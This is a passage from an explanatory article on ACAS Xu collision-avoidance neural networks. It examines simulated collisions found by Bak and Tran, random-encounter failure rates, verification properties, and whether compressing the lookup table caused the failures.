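| Turn at the edge of the range | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | about 490 |
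| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | about 4,260 |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 499 | about 56,000 when tau reaches 0 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 471 | about 75 |

The aircraft in the fast-ownship encounter start with a tau of 75 seconds. In the other three encounters, the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout. Two of the four collisions would not have happened without the system.

In one simulated collision, the networks advised a weak right as soon as the intruder came within 60,760 feet, but the ownship was slow and the aircraft still collided. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably mean retraining the networks, or adding a "do not turn" advisory. The range doesn't look like the main problem, though, because more than 50 seconds remained before the collision when the turn began. The networks advised a weak right for the first 36 of those seconds. In the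 same model, an immediate strong right, held until the ownship was flying parallel to the intruder, would have left about 2,600 feet between their tracks.

Bak and Tran call the tail-chase case particularly concerning. The intruder is behind the ownship and slightly to its left, on a track that will carry it past on the right. The ownship is already moving away from that track. After seven seconds of clear-of-conflict (COC) advisories, the networks command a right turn, which points the ownship away from the intruder's current position but towards its future path.

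| Time (s) | Distance (ft) | Relative heading (degrees) | Advisory | Miss distance if the ownship stopped turning (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | −17.0 | COC | 4,260 |
| 7 | 54,540 | −17.0 | weak right | 4,260 |
| 18 | 43,699 | −0.5 | weak right | 2,650 |
| 29 | 32,849 | 16.0 | weak right | 1,400 |
| 39 | 22,887 | 31.0 | weak right | 650 |
| 49 | 12,754 | 46.0 | weak right | 260 |
| 54 | 7,604 | 53.5 | strong right | 170 |
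| 61 | 254 | 71.5 | – | – |

The last column again assumes straight flight, this time from each point in the trace. For about the first 40 seconds, returning to COC and staying there would have prevented the near mid-air collision, but the networks never do this. Each weak right looks like a small continuation of the one before, and together they turn the ownship 88 degrees into the intruder's path.

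**Fast ownship.** The intruder approaches from the left, almost at right angles. If both aircraft flew straight, they would pass nearly a mile apart horizontally, 36 seconds before losing vertical separation, and then draw apart. Instead, the networks command a right turn at a tau of 70 seconds and maintain it. The turn brings the ownship alongside the intruder at a similar speed, so the two are still together when vertical separation runs out. Bak and Tran think the ownship could have escaped by ending the turn a few seconds early. The trace supports this, since flying straight for the last seven seconds would have left the aircraft about 830 feet apart.

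This is also the least certain of the four. Other papers give 40 seconds as the sixth value of tau, but Bak and Tran list 50, and their trace switches networks accordingly. For about 10 of the 75 seconds, it used a different network than it would have with 40. The final distance is only 1.5 feet inside the limit, so the encounter would be worth rerunning with 40.

In the slow-intruder case, the two aircraft start on a collision course. The networks first advise a turn when the intruder is 35,436 feet away. They advise a weak left for 86 seconds, until the intruder is almost directly behind the ownship. The intruder's bearing then moves from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. The real change is just over one degree, but the network's bearing input jumps from one end of its range to the other. In the same second, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and the ownship turns back across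 the intruder's track.

Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. The switch in advisory was certainly harmful, since continuing the weak left would have given a miss of about 700 feet. It is less certain that the jump caused the switch. When an intruder is directly behind, left and right may be almost equally good, and a system with no numerical jump might also change sides there. The other three encounters cross the same line without any change of advisory. One could test the explanation by giving the network two bearings, just either side of 180 degrees, and checking whether each of the five scores is nearly the same at both, as it should be.

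This encounter is also the most ordinary of the four. The ownship flies at 66 knots and the intruder at 231, while the intruders in the other three fly at around the speed of sound.

### How often do the networks fail?

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, drawing the speeds, bearings and headings uniformly from the networks' whole operating range. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch had an average of 17.07 collisions, or about one per 88,000 encounters. When the altitudes were changing, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million encounters.

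Timing probably explains most of that drop. When altitudes change, the aircraft have to be close together at the exact second tau reaches 0, and the starting values of tau ranged from 25 to 160 seconds. The drop therefore doesn't show that the networks for higher values of tau are hundreds of times better.

In the level collisions, the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. The paper's text describes the intruder as usually slow and the ownship as fast, but its figures show the reverse. 998 feet per second is about the speed of sound at an airliner's cruising altitude. Few real aircraft fly that fast, so uniform sampling probably overstates how often this kind of collision would happen. But the simulations may also understate the risk, because real intruders turn.

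Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, measured what happens when they do. With a straight-flying intruder at the same altitude, they found about 8 collisions per million random encounters, close to the earlier result. When the intruder held a steady turn, the figure rose to between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the direction and rate of the turn. That is roughly 50 to 75 times as many, and these intruders were not even trying to hit the ownship. (The captions describe the figures as collisions per million simulations, but the columns are headed as percentages. Only percentages make sense, because a million simulations can't produce 0.0008 collisions.)

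Random simulation is a poor way to find unusual failures. In 150 million level encounters, the fastest ownship to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, but the backwards search found a level collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

### Fewer collisions than with no system at all

Developers usually judge a collision avoidance system by simulating many encounters with and without it, then comparing the number of near mid-air collisions. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a collision without the system. If the system prevents 990 of them but causes 5 new ones, the total falls from 1,000 to 15. Developers who compare only the totals would see a large improvement but not the 5 new collisions.

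They don't report how many of their random encounters would have ended in collision without a collision avoidance system, but the geometry gives a fair estimate. At a starting distance of about 62,000 feet, two aircraft flying straight will pass within 500 feet of each other only if the bearing falls in a window 0.92 degrees wide. That is 0.26% of all bearings, or about 3,850 encounters in 1.5 million. With the networks, there were 17 collisions. The simulation checks the distance only once a second, so it would miss some of the 3,850, but the networks still seem to prevent more than 99% of the collisions in this idealised setting.

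So the title of Bak and Tran's paper, which calls the compressed system unsafe, is correct by the standard of a proof, but the networks are still far better than no collision avoidance system. Which fact matters more depends on who bears the remaining risk. A pilot who would otherwise have passed a drone at 4,000 feet gains little from the collisions prevented elsewhere.

To separate the two kinds of collision, one could simulate every encounter with and without the system and count separately the collisions that happen only with it. This would be easy to add to either set of simulations.

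### Do the collisions involve property violations?

None of the four published paths enters the region covered by any of the ten standard properties. Properties 1 to 4 require an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second, and the fastest ownship in these paths flies at 964. The other six properties each apply to a single network, and the paths either never use that network or use it in a geometry the property doesn't cover.

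The tail chase shows how little the properties cover. The first wrong turn, seven seconds in, comes from N(1,1), which passes every property tested on it, so repairing all the known violations would not change that turn. In 2017, Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions, and suggested checking this by combining their method with the work on safe regions.

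However, there is also evidence that most of the known violations do not lead to collisions. After the search over all speeds failed, Bak and Tran tried again with ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and rounding steps of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This time no path led back from a collision to a legitimate start. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

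Speeds never change in this model, and property 2 applies only to ownships flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The proof therefore covers every encounter in which a network could violate property 2. In the rounded system, none of these encounters ends in a near mid-air collision with a straight-flying intruder. Bak and Tran don't draw this conclusion, but it concerns most of the known failures and supports the designers' decision to accept them.

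Bak and Tran's analysis isn't quite a proof for the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and at closing speeds above 1,000 feet per second an aircraft could cross the whole collision zone between two checks. They say the analysis could be extended to continuous time.

Whether the violations of properties 7 and 8 can lead to collisions remains open, because they can occur at lower ownship speeds. Simulations started from the known counterexamples could settle part of the question, although a counterexample matters little in practice if no aircraft could reach it from outside the networks' range.

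### Did compression cause the collisions?

Nobody has published a simulation of these four encounters using the original lookup table, so we can't tell whether the bad turns originated in the networks or in the table.

The best evidence on compression in general comes from Julian and colleagues, who simulated 10 million encounters with the table and with successive sets of 45 networks. The simulations included sensor noise, so their rates are not comparable with those above.

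| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,472 |
| First set of 45 networks | 1,846 |
| Networks trained without the extra COC penalty | 1,564 |
| Final set, trained with the in-flight penalties in mind | 1,451 |

The first set had 25% more collisions than the table, so compression can make the system more dangerous. Better training removed the difference. The final figure is slightly lower than the table's, but a gap of 21 in nearly 1,500 could easily be chance. It is unclear which of these sets the public networks most resemble.

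Many collisions also occurred with the table, and an average can't show whether it would have prevented one in a particular encounter. Two networks with the same number of collisions might fail in quite different situations.

In the tail-chase trace, the ownship was initially on course to pass 4,260 feet from the intruder. After two seconds of turning, that distance had fallen to about 3,950 feet, just inside the 4,000-foot limit for the table's extra penalty on COC after a turn. From then on, the penalty, which was meant to stop turns from ending too soon, would have discouraged the ownship from straightening out. If the networks learned this penalty, the collision may be partly a side effect inherited from the table. The penalty can't explain the first turn, because the advisory before it was COC.

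The slow-intruder encounter points more towards compression. Bearings of −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, and a table can store matching scores for them, but a network's scores at the two ends of its input range need not match. But the strong right could also be the table's own advisory for an intruder just left of directly behind.

Running the four encounters with the certified tables could provide a partial answer. Boniol and colleagues have a version of the tables that returns an advisory in microseconds, and the encounters need only a few hundred lookups in total. If the certified tables also steered the ownship into the intruder's path, that would be much more important than anything known about the prototype networks. If they didn't, compression would be a more likely cause, though the tables have also changed since the networks were trained.

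### What other closed-loop studies found

An earlier set of tests gave a more favourable result. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues designed ten encounters at a single altitude and used two verification tools to follow every path from a small area of starting positions. Both tools showed that the ownship stayed clear of the intruder in all ten encounters.

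One of the ten is a tail chase, but its ownship flies at 463 feet per second and its intruder at 900, so the ownship has far more speed to get out of the way than in Bak and Tran's version. All ten are also built around collision courses, which makes them sensible tests of whether the networks prevent collisions but less suited to finding encounters where the networks cause one. One of the tools allowed the ownship to start up to 5,000 feet to either side, so its tests include some encounters that would have been harmless without the networks. The tests also update the networks' advice only every two seconds, while the real system updates its advice every second.

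A later study is harder to interpret. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues followed two encounters from a range of ownship positions 2,000 feet wide. In one, with the ownship at 148 feet per second and the intruder at 579, none of the ownship's possible paths touched the intruder's path, and they judged the encounter safe. In the other, with the ownship at 690 feet per second and the intruder at 1,147, about half of the ownship's possible paths crossed the intruder's.

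Two aircraft whose paths cross on a map may not collide, because they may reach the crossing point at different times. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore call these cases potentially unsafe. Replaying a few of them and recording the smallest distance between the aircraft would show whether any were collisions.

These results fit the random simulations. If only about one level encounter in 88,000 ends in a collision, a dozen chosen scenarios will usually all be safe. The original networks cannot be proved safe at all speeds, because some encounters do end in collisions. Any future proof will have to restrict the speeds, as Bak and Tran did, or change the networks.

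### Evidence from actual flight

All of this evidence comes from simulation. None of the closed-loop studies above reports flying the 45 networks on a real aircraft, or an accident involving them. Julian and colleagues mention a successful flight test of ACAS Xu on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014, but that was two years before the first paper on compressing the table into a network, so it isn't evidence about the networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues still described the networks as only a potential replacement for the table.

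A flight test without a collision would prove little. At a rate of one collision in 88,000 encounters, testers would need about 264,000 random encounters for a 95% chance of seeing one. A more useful flight test would recreate the slow-intruder encounter with a simulated intruder and check whether the ownship makes the same late right turn.
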